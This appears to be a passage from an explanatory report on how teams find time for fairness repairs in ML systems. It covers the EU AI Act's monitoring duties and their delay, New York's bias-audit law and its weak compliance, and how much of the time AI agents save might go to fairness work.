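Fairness repairs would take fewer extra hours if teams combined them with engineering work they had already planned. Suppose a repair would prevent 20 units of harm a day and takes 15 days, nine of them for retraining, checks and a staged release. Done alone, it prevents 1.3 units of daily harm per day of work. If the team is about to rebuild the model anyway, those nine days are already part of the rebuild, so the repair adds only six days and the figure rises to 3.3. The repair would then rank above the ordinary model improvement that scored 2.5 in the earlier triage example.

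Making fairness repairs as part of the next rebuild suits engineers' habits, since they already make small fairness changes readily. However, users have to live with the problem until then. If clicks fall after the rebuild, the team may not know which change was responsible, and restoring the old version would also undo the fairness repair.

### What European law will require

A legal duty can give a manager a reason to pay for fairness work. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the companies that develop them, to monitor those systems after release. As He and colleagues explain, Article 72 requires providers to collect, document and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. This includes checking for discriminatory results.

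Systems used for hiring count as high-risk, as do many used for credit or school admissions. An ordinary video recommender does not, so the duty would leave out many of the systems that Yan and colleagues' interviewees built. The duty could apply to a recommender that matches people with jobs. The law also covers companies outside Europe that put their systems on the European market, as the marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows. The Digital Services Act separately requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce certain risks and to undergo audits.

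The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that postponed the rules, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

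Companies also don't know exactly what a monitoring plan should contain. The European Commission was going to issue a binding template, but according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, it now only has to publish guidance that includes a template, by 2 September 2027. That deadline is three months before the hiring rules start, and the job platform's monitor took five months to build. Providers must still have a monitoring system and a plan.

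Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU mainly gained time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment did too little to reduce those demands. The delay could help a team that wants to build a monitor, but it also lets managers put the work off for another year.

The amendment may not have fully solved the data problem either. Before it was adopted, He and colleagues warned that the permission to use sensitive data for finding bias covered development data but not monitoring a system's live results. The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still links the permission for providers of high-risk systems to the rules on development data, but contains no such link for companies that only use those systems. An employer might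 therefore have clearer permission to check a hiring tool's live results than the developer who has to monitor it.

It is uncertain whether the duty will lead to repairs. Providers must use monitoring results in their risk management, and Article 20 of the Act requires them to correct, withdraw or disable a system if they have reason to think it breaks the rules. But the Act does not specify what gap triggers that step, so the provider must first judge whether a gap matters. A company could therefore write a monitoring plan, track its gaps on a dashboard and conclude each quarter that they are acceptable.

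Companies understandably want to do the paperwork only once. The job platform wanted its dashboards and reports to serve both its own managers and regulators. That saves time, but it may also encourage staff to produce tidy reports instead of looking for problems. A data science manager in Madaio and colleagues' study feared that if a compliance officer made the checklist compulsory, people would "just do it as busywork".

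US lending is a more encouraging example, because the risk of action by regulators seems to have led lenders to change their models as well as write reports.

### New York's audit law

New York City already requires bias audits, but the visible results have been disappointing. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions. These employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for race and sex bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

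For *Null Compliance*, published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. Eighteen employers, or about 5%, had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice. The employers without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and employers have a lot of freedom to decide that a tool falls outside the definition. An outsider who finds nothing on a company's website can't tell which explanation is right.

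Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on the city's checks of 32 companies. City officials had found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 possible cases at the same companies.

Nearly all the published audits that Wright and colleagues found had ratios between groups above 0.8, the usual rule-of-thumb threshold. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have withheld their audits or decided that the law didn't cover them.

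The law doesn't require an employer to repair a tool that performs poorly. An employer can pay for an audit, publish a poor result and keep using the tool without any engineer working on the model. Publicity might still push the employer to act, but only if people can find the audit. Audits are also annual, so a gap that appears a month after one could last 11 months before the next.

New York's rule requires an outside audit once a year, which a company can buy without changing how its engineers work. The EU's rules will require continuing monitoring, which is harder to do without engineers because someone has to connect the live data and maintain the connection.

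### AI agents and the hours they free

AI agents and other automation could reduce the operational work that crowds out fairness work. Meta reports that DrP, its software for investigating incidents, cut the average time to resolve them by 20%.

This may release less time for fairness work than expected. Suppose an engineer spends 12 hours a week on two incidents, and automation saves 20% of the labour as well as the waiting. If lack of time was the only obstacle, all 2.4 hours saved could go to fairness work. If the engineer follows the company's incentives and gives fairness a tenth of any free time, as in the earlier example, it gets about 14 minutes a week.

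Meta's reports on other automation suggest that much of the saved time goes to work other than fairness. Instagram launched models more often after automating most of its capacity testing, and engineers in ad ranking each took on more models. Meta gives no figures for fairness work in either case, so some of the time may have gone there. But more launches mean more chances to introduce a gap between groups, and more versions to check.

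Agents could do some of the fairness work. Most of the five months at the job platform went into building data connections and dashboards, and agents now do that kind of programming well. An agent could also compare the model's results across groups after every retraining, search for more examples like the one in a user's complaint, and draft a repair for an engineer to review. This might help small companies most, since they often can't afford a specialist.

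A language model could label clips cheaply, but it might make more mistakes in the same minority language that the filter handles badly, and the check would then miss the problem. People would still have to verify a sample of its labels and decide which gaps are acceptable. An agent told only to increase viewing time also has no more reason to work on fairness than an engineer with the same target.

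A company that wants automation to benefit fairness work could decide how to divide the saved hours before they become free. If it expects an agent to save a team 20 hours a week, it could assign five of them to fairness and set model targets based on the other 15. Once the team has promised more launches, it will be much harder to get those five hours back for fairness work.
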